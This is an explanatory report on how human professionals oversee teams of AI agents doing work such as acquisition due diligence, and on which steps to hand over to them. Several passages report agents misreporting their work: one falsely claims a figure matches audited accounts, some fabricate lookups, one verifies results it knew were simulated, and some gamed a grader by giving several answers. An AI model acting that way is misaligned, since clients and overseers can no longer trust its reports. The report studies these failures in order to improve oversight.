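# Human oversight of multi-agent AI systems in professional analysis

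## How teams of AI agents do professional analysis, and what oversight means

Human oversight of multi-agent AI systems means supervising teams of AI agents closely enough to notice and correct their failures. In professional analysis, these teams do what lawyers, accountants, financial analysts, doctors and scientists used to do themselves. They read the evidence, apply a method and draft a conclusion that a client, court, patient or regulator then acts on.

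This is already happening in company acquisitions. In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte launched a deal platform that combines AI tools with a framework for managing agents. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Deloitte launches AI M&A platform used in 1,000 deals* that the platform was already in use across more than 1,000 client engagements. The law firm Ropes & Gray is building a tool with OpenAI that follows the steps its lawyers take when reviewing a deal's documents. Sugue (2026) writes in *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* that the tool is meant to produce a report in hours instead of several days, with lawyers still overseeing the output.

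### Agents and teams of agents

An agent is a language model connected to tools. It plans and carries out steps towards a goal that someone has set. A model on its own only produces text. It acts through the software around it, which *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness shows the model the task and the relevant material, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a spreadsheet. The harness carries out the action and shows the model the result, and the loop repeats.

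For a supervisor, the important difference between an agent and a chatbot is that the agent has discretion. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the user of an agent delegates both a task and the decision about which procedure to follow. Their study draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory.

A multi-agent system is a group of agents with different roles that pass work to one another to complete one job. *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes it as several instances of a language model running with separate conversation contexts and coordinated by code. Two agents in a team may therefore be the same model given different instructions and files. Neither has access to what the other has read until that information is passed on.

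The main reason to use a team of agents, despite its drawbacks, is the volume of material. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes an imitation deal that Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, built to test agents. The deal has more than 3,500 documents, which come to about 45 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. No agent can hold that much at once. The lead agent in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) could hold 200,000 tokens, about 1/225 of the total. A team can divide the reading among its agents, but it is more expensive to run, since Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

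### Five agents examine a company

Suppose a client wants to buy a software company and has agreed on a rough price. Before signing, the client asks a professional firm for due diligence, an examination of the company's contracts, accounts and liabilities that should establish what it is worth and what could go wrong. The seller puts the documents into a virtual data room, a shared online archive. Dozens of specialists would normally spend thousands of hours reviewing them, but this firm assigns the first review to five AI agents.

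The partner in charge starts with a short request to review the data room, find whatever threatens the deal or the price, and draft a report. Real requests are about this loose. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes test tasks modelled on a partner's requests to an associate, with instructions that average fifty words.

The partner's request goes to the orchestrator, the agent that divides the job, assigns the parts and assembles the result. Each assignment has to be much more explicit than that request. Anthropic found that an agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When its lead agent told others only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two more duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

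A document reader then goes through the data room, turns scanned pages into text and produces an index of what each file is, whom it binds and what seems to be missing. The accounts agent uses the financial statements and ledgers to build a spreadsheet model of revenue, debts and cash. The contracts agent reads the customer, supplier and lease agreements and lists the clauses that the sale would trigger, with page references.

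Say the contracts agent finds that one customer may cancel if the company changes hands, and the spreadsheet shows that this customer accounts for 30% of revenue. Neither agent has both facts, so the orchestrator has to connect them and send the combined finding to the writer, the fifth agent, which drafts the report.

A handoff is the passing of a result, file or instruction from one agent to another, or from an agent to a person. Agents usually pass on a summary. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details are often lost after several handoffs through an orchestrator. Suppose the customer may cancel only if the buyer is one of its competitors. If the contracts agent leaves that condition out of its list, the writer will draft a confident paragraph about a risk that may not exist, and nothing in the paragraph will look wrong.

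The system records the messages, tool calls and intermediate results of the run in a trace, which the client never sees. The client receives a memorandum with a summary, a contract-by-contract analysis, and a severity rating and recommended response for each risk. This memorandum is the basis for decisions about the price, what the seller must guarantee and whose consent the buyer needs before closing.

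Published systems look much like this one. *Aethel* (2026), a research system for financial diligence, has an orchestrator and specialist agents for liquidity, valuation, and contradictions between a company's public and private reports. A synthesizer settles discrepancies and compiles the memo. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) describes a system that produces a finished report and emails it after a single trigger by an analyst. Where its sources have no data, the system marks the gap so that the model does not invent a figure. In *Agents for financial services* (2026), Anthropic offers firms ready-made agents that build financial models, review valuations, and audit statements, and it expects users to approve the work before it reaches a client.

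### What makes the work professional analysis

Professional analysis is work in which someone examines evidence by an accepted method to reach a conclusion that someone else relies on. An agent can produce a correct answer without following an accepted method, as Passi and Singh observed in a laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average the speed of each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly, for which it had plenty of data, to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the figures fell within tolerance and passed the automatic check. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The team found the shortcut only by going back through the agent's steps.

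Passi and Singh distinguish between a method, which a profession has agreed on and can defend, and an agent's working, which is the steps it happened to take. The accounts agent could make the same mistake by estimating a year's revenue from one typical quarter. The estimate might be close, but the client would still be paying for a number that nobody could justify if the seller disputed it.

Following a method does not settle every question either. Pereyra observes that a clause letting a customer cancel a million-dollar contract may stop one deal and be a nuisance in another. The analyst has to judge which is true for the particular buyer and business.

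The responsible professional is the named person who adopts the final analysis and answers for it to the client, court, patient or regulator. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026), a commentary on private equity deals, warns that unexamined AI output could lead to claims after closing for fraud, breach of the seller's assurances or loss of value.

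The usual way of scoring AI can overstate how useful a report is, because someone relies on the whole report. Grupen and colleagues describe a task about a fictional $458 million acquisition, with nine legal issues hidden in the documents and 57 criteria for the finished memo. A memo that meets 54 of the criteria has a criterion pass rate (the share of requirements met) of about 95%. It still counts as a failure under the benchmark's all-pass rate, which is the share of pieces of work that meet every requirement. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, since one of the missing two could change the economics of the deal. That seems right for risks, but the criteria in such tasks also cover things like formatting, so a memo can fail without missing anything a client would care about.

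### What oversight consists of

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. The fallacy in their title is the common view of oversight as a person somewhere in the process with a button to press.

Knowledge means understanding what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what its settings change. For instance, current models tend to search by keyword and read selectively, according to Pereyra, while diligence requires someone to read everything. A partner who knows this will ask for a list of the files that no agent opened. Observation means being able to see and interpret the steps between request and report, including the assumptions in the spreadsheet and the documents behind each finding. Control means being able to direct the work, for example by closing certain folders to an agent or forbidding it to contact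 the seller. Intervention means acting in time to pause the agents, redirect them, undo what they did or shut them down.

Intervention depends on the other three. A partner who can stop the run at any moment but cannot tell what the contracts agent is doing has no basis for deciding when to stop it. Yet in the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. Passi and Singh suggest that this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

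A 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers produced a similar list. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to reduce risk sufficiently. They say its effectiveness depends on access to the relevant facts, power to change the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. Passi and Singh's four components do not include intentions, which matter in an acquisition. A partner whose fee depends on the deal closing may have ample knowledge and authority but still not look very hard for a clause that would stop the deal.

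Oversight can take place at three times. Before the run, the professional sets limits and gives directions, which Passi and Singh call steering. It is hard to decide how much to specify, because agents given too little instruction choose the method themselves, and a professional who gives too much has already done a good part of the work.

People monitor the agents during the run. The firm can set an approval point, where the agents must stop until a person agrees, or arrange for escalation, in which the agents pass a case to a person when a set condition is met. Nobody can follow everything several agents are doing, so it helps to pick a few signals that would expose a broken method. One of the laboratory's researchers looked at a plot of the movements of a walking fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they did not, something earlier had gone wrong. For the accounts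 agent, a comparable signal is whether revenue by customer adds up to the total in the audited accounts.

Auditing happens after the run, when people review the result and the trace. If the result is wrong, they also need to find which agent, step or component caused it, which is called failure attribution. Passi and Singh find that research and many existing systems rely heavily on this last stage, although the EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use.

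### Ninety messages for one trivia question

Auditing sounds like the safe choice, because the trace is complete and there is no clock running. The trouble is its length. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gave a team of five agents this question: of the US cities where presidents were born, which two lie farthest apart from west to east? The team had an orchestrator, an agent that wrote code, one that ran it, one that read files and one that browsed the web. They exchanged 90 messages before they produced an answer. The log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading at an ordinary pace, and the answer was wrong. (The correct one is Braintree and Honolulu.)

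The researchers chose this question because the team kept failing it, so the run can't be used to estimate how often agents err, and agents have improved a great deal since. But better models have not solved the problem of how much there is to read. A one-sentence question produced a log as long as a research paper, and the due-diligence team has thousands of documents to review.

Passi and Singh note that even with a full log, a reader often cannot tell why the system treated one agent's response as authoritative, or why it changed strategy halfway. They consider asking the agent for its reasons a poor substitute, because its explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

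Reviewers are therefore tempted to read the memorandum, find it sensible and sign it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Better agents can strengthen this bias, because people who have seen a system succeed many times grow complacent and stop looking for the occasional failure.

Experiments can measure a reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of real errors the reviewer finds, and wrong-override rate, which is the share of correct results the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

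The firm with the five agents faces three practical questions: what to delegate, what to check and when, and who is responsible if the client overpays. Indexing the data room is easy to delegate, but judging whether the big customer would really cancel may not be. The firm has to choose its checks because nobody will read the whole trace. The parties who might be held responsible include the provider, which built the AI system, the deployer, which is the firm that used it, and the partner who signed. Passi and Singh worry that the blame will fall on whoever was closest to the output, even if that person never had the means to prevent the error.

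## Deciding which parts of the analysis to hand over

Agents now meet nearly every individual requirement of a typical legal assignment, but most of their finished work still has something wrong with it. The best recent figures come from Harvey's legal benchmark, which the testing company Vals AI runs on 120 tasks that Harvey has not released. The agent gets a short request, a folder of documents and tools for reading and writing files, but no internet access. Two language models then grade the result against a list of yes-or-no criteria. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), as of November 19, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first, meeting 96.30% of the criteria but meeting all of them on only 27.08% of tasks.

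### Where the missing 4% goes

Grupen and colleagues count more than 75,000 criteria across the public version's 1,250 tasks, or about 60 per task. If the unreleased tasks are similar, an agent that misses 3.7% of the criteria leaves about 2.2 faults in the average document (60 × 0.037).

If those faults occurred at random, the chance of a document having none would be 0.963 to the power of 60, or about 10%. The actual figure is 27%, so the faults must cluster in certain documents. The other 73% of documents average about three faults each.

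The way Harvey writes its criteria explains some of this. In the $458 million acquisition task, each hidden issue has four to nine criteria covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action, so an agent that overlooks the issue can fail all of them. Shorter tasks are also easier to finish without a mistake.

Because errors tend to cluster, a reviewer can treat one wrong figure as a reason to reread everything around it. The clustering helps less in deciding what to delegate, since nearly three in four documents still need correcting and nothing in the text shows which ones.

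The leaderboard includes no lawyers, so it doesn't show how often a good associate would meet all 60 criteria. It may not be often. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared documents produced by AI systems with real documents by finance professionals on 20 tasks. The professionals' documents scored 73.7 out of 100 and the AI systems' scored between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping margins of error. Because AI models did the grading and there were only 20 tasks, this is weak evidence that agents have caught up with professionals. It is better evidence that a perfect score is a stricter standard than professionals themselves meet.

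The rankings are a poor guide to which model a firm should use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are the two models at the top of a general capability index from the research institute Epoch AI. On the legal tasks, Fable 5.2 came 37th of 44, with 5% of its work faultless, and GPT-6.2 Astra came 12th. However, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields that include finance and law. Differences of two or three points at the top of the legal list mean little, because with 120 tasks the standard error is about four points.

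Drafts are also cheap. Gemini 4 Argon's runs cost $10.55 each and took 29 minutes on average. Muse Ember, which came second by completing 25% of tasks without a fault, cost 12 cents per run. At those prices, nearly all the cost of delegating comes from paying people to check the work.

Scores were much lower six months earlier, in May 2026. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best model completed 7.1% of tasks without a fault. Some of the rise since then comes from changes to the test. Harvey has removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met, and a single impossible criterion makes a task impossible to pass. In the May runs, agents that checked and revised a draft scored 1.5 points higher on average, while those that skipped the review scored 1.2 points lower. Both differences are large relative to the best total of 7.1%.

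### The same task, four times

An agent can also get a task right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 240 tasks, 80 each from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tests come from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and grade tasks for AI. The agent works in a simulated office with emails, spreadsheets and irrelevant files. Claude Fable 5.1 did best on a single attempt, with 68.6%. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

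Agents' failures seem to be concentrated in particular tasks, so running an agent again may not expose its errors. No system scored above 68.6% on one attempt. If every attempt at every task had those odds, independently of the others, a system would pass all four attempts only 22% of the time (0.686 to the power of 4). GPT-6 Astra passed all four on 56.3% of tasks. It must therefore solve some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. A firm can test its own tasks to find out which are which.

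Some of the failures happened because the agents didn't look for the information they needed. The right assumption for a calculation was often in an email or an old spreadsheet, and the agents were told in their instructions that files and messages might contain such information. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched them in only about 15%, though both did considerably better when they did.

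Mercor also had to change its grader to stop rewarding evasion. In July it found models giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer, because the old grader gave credit if any of them was right. The new grader gives such responses zero. A client would also see no value in them, because a buyer who gets three valuations and no reason to prefer one still has to do the valuation.

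### The package scores lower than its parts

Real projects last for weeks, and the facts change along the way. For *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 13 experts to rebuild 11 real projects, including a financial due diligence, a set of legal agreements and a drug safety report. They divided the projects into 150 subtasks, each building on the agent's own earlier files. About 64% of the source files arrived after the work had begun. They scored each subtask as the agent submitted it and then scored the final package.

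Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the final package the client would have received, with 65.0 out of 100, but it averaged 79.8 on the subtasks. All seven systems scored lower on the package than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points. The gap was much wider on the due-diligence project, where Claude Opus 5 averaged 88.4 on the subtasks and 54.6 on the package.

Stricter marking could explain some of this, because the final package is also checked for whether its files agree and whether the recipient can use them. But the systems did not do worst on those checks. Their average scores ranged from 50.9 to 73.0 for agreement between files and from 38.1 to 65.7 for the quality of the individual final files. This suggests that agents have trouble keeping their earlier work up to date.

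In one case from the due-diligence project, new feedback corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent, running on GLM 5.2, wrote the new figure in its change note but left the old one in the table used in the calculation. Anyone who read only the note would have thought the correction was done.

Completeness was the highest of the five quality scores for every system, averaging 75.8, while usability averaged 54.4. So a report can cover everything the client requested and still be hard to act on. Newer models have since replaced some of those in the study, so the scores would probably be higher today, but it is harder to guess whether the gap would be smaller.

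Investment bankers saw a similar weakness in older models. In *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows*, Lau, Wei and colleagues worked with 175 bankers to build tasks that required agents to produce financial models, slides and reports from a data room. Some of the tasks would take a banker eight hours. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 33.8% of them, and inconsistency between the files was among the main obstacles. Results were worse on the harder work in *Agents' Last Exam*, for which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,000 professional tasks with over 250 industry experts. Agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest group on average.

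### Freelance projects and difficult diagnoses

The fastest improvement is on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Evaluators compare the agent's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

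These are whole jobs that take a human 29 hours on average, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). They are mostly design, video, music and 3D modelling, chosen because an evaluator can judge the result by looking or listening. A client can see that an animation is wrong, but an acquisition report that omits a contract looks just like a complete one.

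The most striking comparison of AI with professionals comes from medicine. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* that tested a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes how the test works. The doctor or system starts with a short summary and has to request each further detail. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific question. The score depends on the final diagnosis and on the cost of the visits and tests.

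MAI-DxO works as a panel of five doctors, all played by one language model. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, explains the roles:

- The first doctor keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and revises it as evidence arrives.
- Another picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would separate the rival diagnoses.
- A challenger looks for evidence against the diagnosis that the panel currently favours.
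- A cost controller suggests cheaper tests and can veto an expensive one that would add little.
- A checker looks for contradictions in the reasoning and errors in the names of the tests.

One patient had weak legs, frequent falls, bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. The panel noticed that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, so it tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy. The challenger's role is to prevent mistakes like GPT-5's, but one case can't establish that the challenger was the reason the panel reached a different diagnosis.

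The system diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that the doctors scored 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a set of emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. But the doctors were internists and general practitioners, and hospitals would normally send cases this hard to specialists or a team.

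The study was also a simulation, so it did not measure patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. The case file already contained the bleeding gums and the diet, which somebody on a ward would have to notice and write down.

### What organisations have handed over so far

Evidence of actual use is less precise than these scores. Deloitte's count of more than 1,000 client engagements covers the whole platform. It doesn't show which steps agents carried out or how much of their work the staff kept. In law, the Ropes & Gray tool is still in development.

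For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) tried to measure use directly. It had Claude answer questions about anonymised records of how people used Claude in November 2025, including how much autonomy they gave it and whether they used it for work. The data cover only one company's models and predate any 2026 releases.

In *When agents outnumber accountants*, Ung (2026) writes that 40 agents for every person would not be surprising at accounting firms in the near future. This figure is an opinion about the profession's future, and no count of agents in use supports it.

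In medicine, Microsoft has arranged a study with patients at a Boston hospital. An earlier study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on diagnostic reasoning, including on real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to use such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients.

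Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on their institute's regular work and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but every one of those tasks would have been sent back for revision or rejected if an employee had submitted it.

In one experiment, a model set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled a colleague who read only the conclusion.

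One task, making basic charts, dropped out of the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, Hong tested six newer models on Epoch's work, and none met the employee standard.

### Whole jobs or assistance

The best argument for handing over whole jobs is that a human reviewer can make the result worse. The medical figures illustrate this, if they are taken at face value and both rates apply to the same cases. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of cases, so the doctors were right where it was wrong in at most 17%. Its accuracy was 47 points higher than theirs, so it was right where they were wrong in at least 47% of cases, and in 64% if the doctors reached that maximum. When only one of them was right, it was therefore the system at least three times out of four. A doctor who overruled it whenever they disagreed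 would do more harm than good.

Dividing a job also adds a cost, because someone must read each part as it comes back, decide whether it is good enough and pass it on, and that person's time costs far more than the agent's. Liu and colleagues imagine one-person companies in which an individual sets the goals and oversees agents through to delivery. The Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so a firm that designs its procedures around the failures of 2026 may be paying for checks it no longer needs in 2027.

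One argument for keeping agents as assistants comes from the due-diligence project in *DeliverBench*, where the agent's work would have looked excellent part by part but mediocre as a complete package. A firm that assembles the parts itself uses the agent where it is strongest, though the firm must then make the files consistent with each other.

Brand and Burnham say that the usual tests are too tidy to justify handing over a job. In these tests, the agent receives one fixed request and returns one result, with no questions to the client and no change of plan. They expect agents with high scores to speed up isolated tasks, while people spend more of their time planning and checking.

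The accuracy argument depends on measuring both the agents and the reviewers on the same kind of case. Microsoft could do that because each of its cases had a known diagnosis. A due-diligence report has no known answers to check it against, and some of its errors will appear only after the client owns the company. Until a firm has measured its own agents, it has no good reason to assume that its partners would make the agents' reports worse. It therefore makes sense to delegate single steps at first and combine them as the firm's own results justify it.

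### Four questions for each step

A firm can decide by listing the steps of a job and putting four questions to each.

**Does checking take less time than doing the work?** That depends on the kind of error. Suppose the data room holds 600 contracts and the contracts agent lists 40 that the sale would affect. Checking those 40 against their page references might take three minutes each, or two hours in total. Finding a contract that the agent wrongly left out means reading the other 560, which at 20 minutes each takes about 187 hours, nearly as long as the original job. Where omissions matter, the firm has to find a faster way to look for them or accept that it has not fully checked the step.

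**How serious is an error, and can anyone undo it?** A wrong label in an index takes a few minutes to fix, but an email telling the seller the buyer's highest price can't be taken back. Many errors in a deal are cheap to correct before signing and very expensive afterwards, so the same step may need more care as the signing date approaches.

**Are the necessary facts in the files?** An agent can't find what nobody wrote down. For example, the client may have told the partner over lunch that it plans to close the company's second office, which would turn a long lease from an asset into a problem. If only one person knows a fact, that person has to write it down or do the step themselves. Even when the fact is in the files, the agent still has to look for it, and the Mercor results show that some models often don't.

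**Does the law reserve the act for a licensed person?** Many countries let only qualified people give certain kinds of legal advice, sign an audit opinion or prescribe a drug. The rules differ by country and profession. An agent may still be able to draft the advice, opinion or prescription, but its accuracy doesn't change who is allowed to issue it.

If the law restricts a step, the firm should give agents at most the preparation. If facts needed for a step are missing, a person should keep it until someone supplies them. Agents may prepare a draft for an act that can't be undone, but a person should carry it out. The firm should hand over any other step if checking the agents' work takes much less effort than doing the step itself. Otherwise, handing it over makes sense only where an undetected error would do little damage, or where the firm's own tests show the agents to be at least as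 reliable as its staff.

The table applies this to the acquisition. The answers are judgements about a typical deal, and another firm could reasonably differ on several.

| Step | Checking against doing | Cost of an error | Facts in the files? | Reserved by law? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index the data room | Much cheaper: compare file counts and open a sample | Low, unless an important file disappears from view | Yes | No | Hand over |
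| List the contracts that the sale affects | Cheap for listed clauses, expensive for omissions | High, but correctable before signing | Yes, if the seller uploaded everything | Usually not | Hand over the list; a person also reads the largest contracts |
| Model revenue, debt and cash | Cheaper: compare totals with the audited accounts | High, because it affects the price | Mostly | No | Hand over, after a person has chosen the method |
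| Judge whether the main customer would leave | About the same, since the reviewer needs the same knowledge | High, and hard to recover after closing | No | No | Keep; agents collect the evidence |
| Send questions to the seller | Cheap: read the list | Possibly high, and nobody can unsend it | Partly | No | Agents draft, a person sends |
| Draft the memorandum | Cheaper, if each finding has a source | High once the client acts on it | Yes, after a person has settled the findings | Drafting usually not | Hand over the draft |
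| Advise the client on price and terms | About the same | Very high, and mostly final after signing | No | The legal advice often is | Keep |

The contracts row is the hardest to decide. Gemini 4 Argon met 97.3% of the criteria on corporate acquisition tasks, and a tired associate reading the 400th contract may well do worse. But one omitted contract can matter more than everything on the list. One compromise is to have a person read the largest contracts in full. A few customers often account for much of a company's revenue, so a small number of contracts can cover most of the money. However, a small contract with an unusual liability would not get this check.

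The customer row is different because a better model would not change the answer. Whether the customer would leave depends on how its managers feel about the buyer, and the quickest way to find out may be for someone to call them, if the seller allows it.

Before relying on such a table, the firm should test the agents on a closed deal whose problems it now knows. It can give them the original data room, repeat each step at least four times, and count the results that needed no correction. It should also record how long the checking took, because handing over a step that takes eight hours to do and ten to check saves no time, however good the draft is. A single old deal is a small sample and may have had unusually few problems, but the firm will still learn more about its own work from this test than from a leaderboard. It will have to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

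## Arranging the agents so that errors can be seen

After deciding which steps to hand over, a firm has to decide how many agents to use, who directs them, and what each must record when it passes work on. These choices affect how many errors the team makes and whether a wrong figure leaves any sign that a partner or another agent could notice.

### One wrong revenue figure

Suppose the company for sale had audited revenue of $20 million last year. The seller's presentation gives $24 million. A footnote explains that this is the latest month multiplied by twelve and that it includes contracts nobody has signed yet. The client plans to pay four times revenue, and the error then travels through six steps:

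1. The document reader enters "revenue: $24 million" in its index and leaves out the footnote.
2. The orchestrator copies the figure into its instructions, so every other agent starts from a false assumption.
3. The accounts agent is supposed to compare the figure with the audited accounts, but it can't read the scan. It writes "agrees with audited accounts" anyway.
4. The contracts agent calculates that the largest customer, which pays $6 million a year, provides 25% of revenue. The true share is 30%. Two agents have now used $24 million, so the orchestrator treats the figure as confirmed, although both took it from the same index.
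5. The contracts agent adds up the customer invoices, gets $20 million and reports the difference. The orchestrator asks for a note about the timing of invoices and keeps the old figure.
6. The writer drafts a memorandum that supports a price of $96 million instead of $80 million.

Only the accounts agent did something plainly wrong. The others made small omissions or trusted a colleague.

Recorded runs show how losing a caveat early can lead to errors later. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a sales team using ten different models. In a meeting, a finance manager said they were personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. Agents then summarised the meeting, updated the customer database and wrote to the customer. Of 146 first summaries, 137 misstated how tentative the remark was, but only 3 misstated whether the committee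 had decided. Of the 150 database entries that followed, 43 got the decision wrong. Of 150 customer emails, 38 (25%) were wrong about whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval.

A likely explanation is that losing a qualification does little harm until an agent has to fill in a status field. By then, nothing in the agent's input shows that the answer is "not yet".

### Six steps at 97%

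If six steps depend on one another and each is right 97% of the time, the result is right 83% of the time (0.97⁶), so about one report in six would be wrong even though every agent looks reliable.

Elina (2026), in *Maat*, treats this multiplication only as an intuition, because agents' errors are not independent. But it is exact if 97% is each agent's success rate when its input is correct and no later step corrects an earlier error. A firm that also counts runs that had already gone wrong before reaching an agent will measure a lower rate for each agent and so underestimate the team's success rate.

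Later steps do sometimes repair earlier ones. In the discount simulation, the agents caught 60 of 96 errors that appeared at a handoff before they reached the customer. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a formula for a step that someone checks and, if necessary, repeats once:

new error rate = e(1 − q) + e × q × r

Here e is the step's original error rate, q is the share of errors that the check catches, and r is the error rate of the second attempt. With e and r at 3% and q at 80%, the error rate falls to about 0.7%, and six such steps produce a correct result 96% of the time. But if half of the errors would also mislead the checker, q falls to 40% and the result is correct only 89% of the time. The formula assumes that the check never spoils a correct result.

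A later agent can therefore repair an error if it has evidence the earlier agent didn't use, compares the earlier agent's result with that evidence, and can get the wrong value replaced wherever others have used it. The contracts agent had the invoices and made the comparison, but it couldn't change the figure.

### Evidence that nobody used

This situation seems to be common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to its origin. In the 88 runs where they could measure the position, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through. The failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Of the original errors, 42% were bad decisions by agents that had adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never happened.

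In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. An agent received it and never mentioned it in 41 runs, and an agent acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

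Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or tool flagged one in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the team made a new plan but kept the belief that had spoiled the old one.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. An AI model, Claude, did the annotation, and no group of human annotators has repeated it. Most of the tasks were general questions, with no client and no person supervising. A reader who knows that a run failed can also spot contrary evidence more easily. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often successful teams also ignore evidence.

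*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. In these debates, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Even among the successful debates, 91% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents corrected errors more often in the successful debates. They failed to recover from errors in 37% of those debates, compared with 94% of the failed ones, and agreed too early in 20%, compared with 71%.

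When the initial majority was wrong, it stayed wrong about two times in three, and four times in five on finance questions. The debates used open models, some of them very small, so stronger models may do better. Still, the two studies' findings are broadly consistent, and a firm should probably spend more effort on making sure that corrections get through than on preventing every first mistake.

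### Fourteen failure types and a misleading number

The best-known list of what goes wrong in agent teams is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri and Pan (2025) and their co-authors developed it from 150 traces with the help of human experts, then extended it to more than 1,600 traces from seven systems. It has fourteen types in three groups, with shares that Elina takes from the current version:

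- **System design (44.2%):** an agent disobeys the task or its role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history, or doesn't know when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents (32.3%):** an agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input, or acts against its own reasoning.
- **Verification (23.5%):** the team stops too early, checks little or nothing, or checks incorrectly.

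*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these groups to three places for a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs, and the conditions for accepting the joint result. The list is less useful for deciding what to check. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of their runs, with five kinds of original error behind it. Some verifiers failed to ask for the source of an invented fact, while others approved a good answer to the wrong question.

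MAST is also based on teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that hold private information, as a buyer's and a seller's agents would. In that setting, some MAST failure types can't occur, such as losing the shared conversation history. Others get worse, including distortion of the task when one agent delegates it to another.

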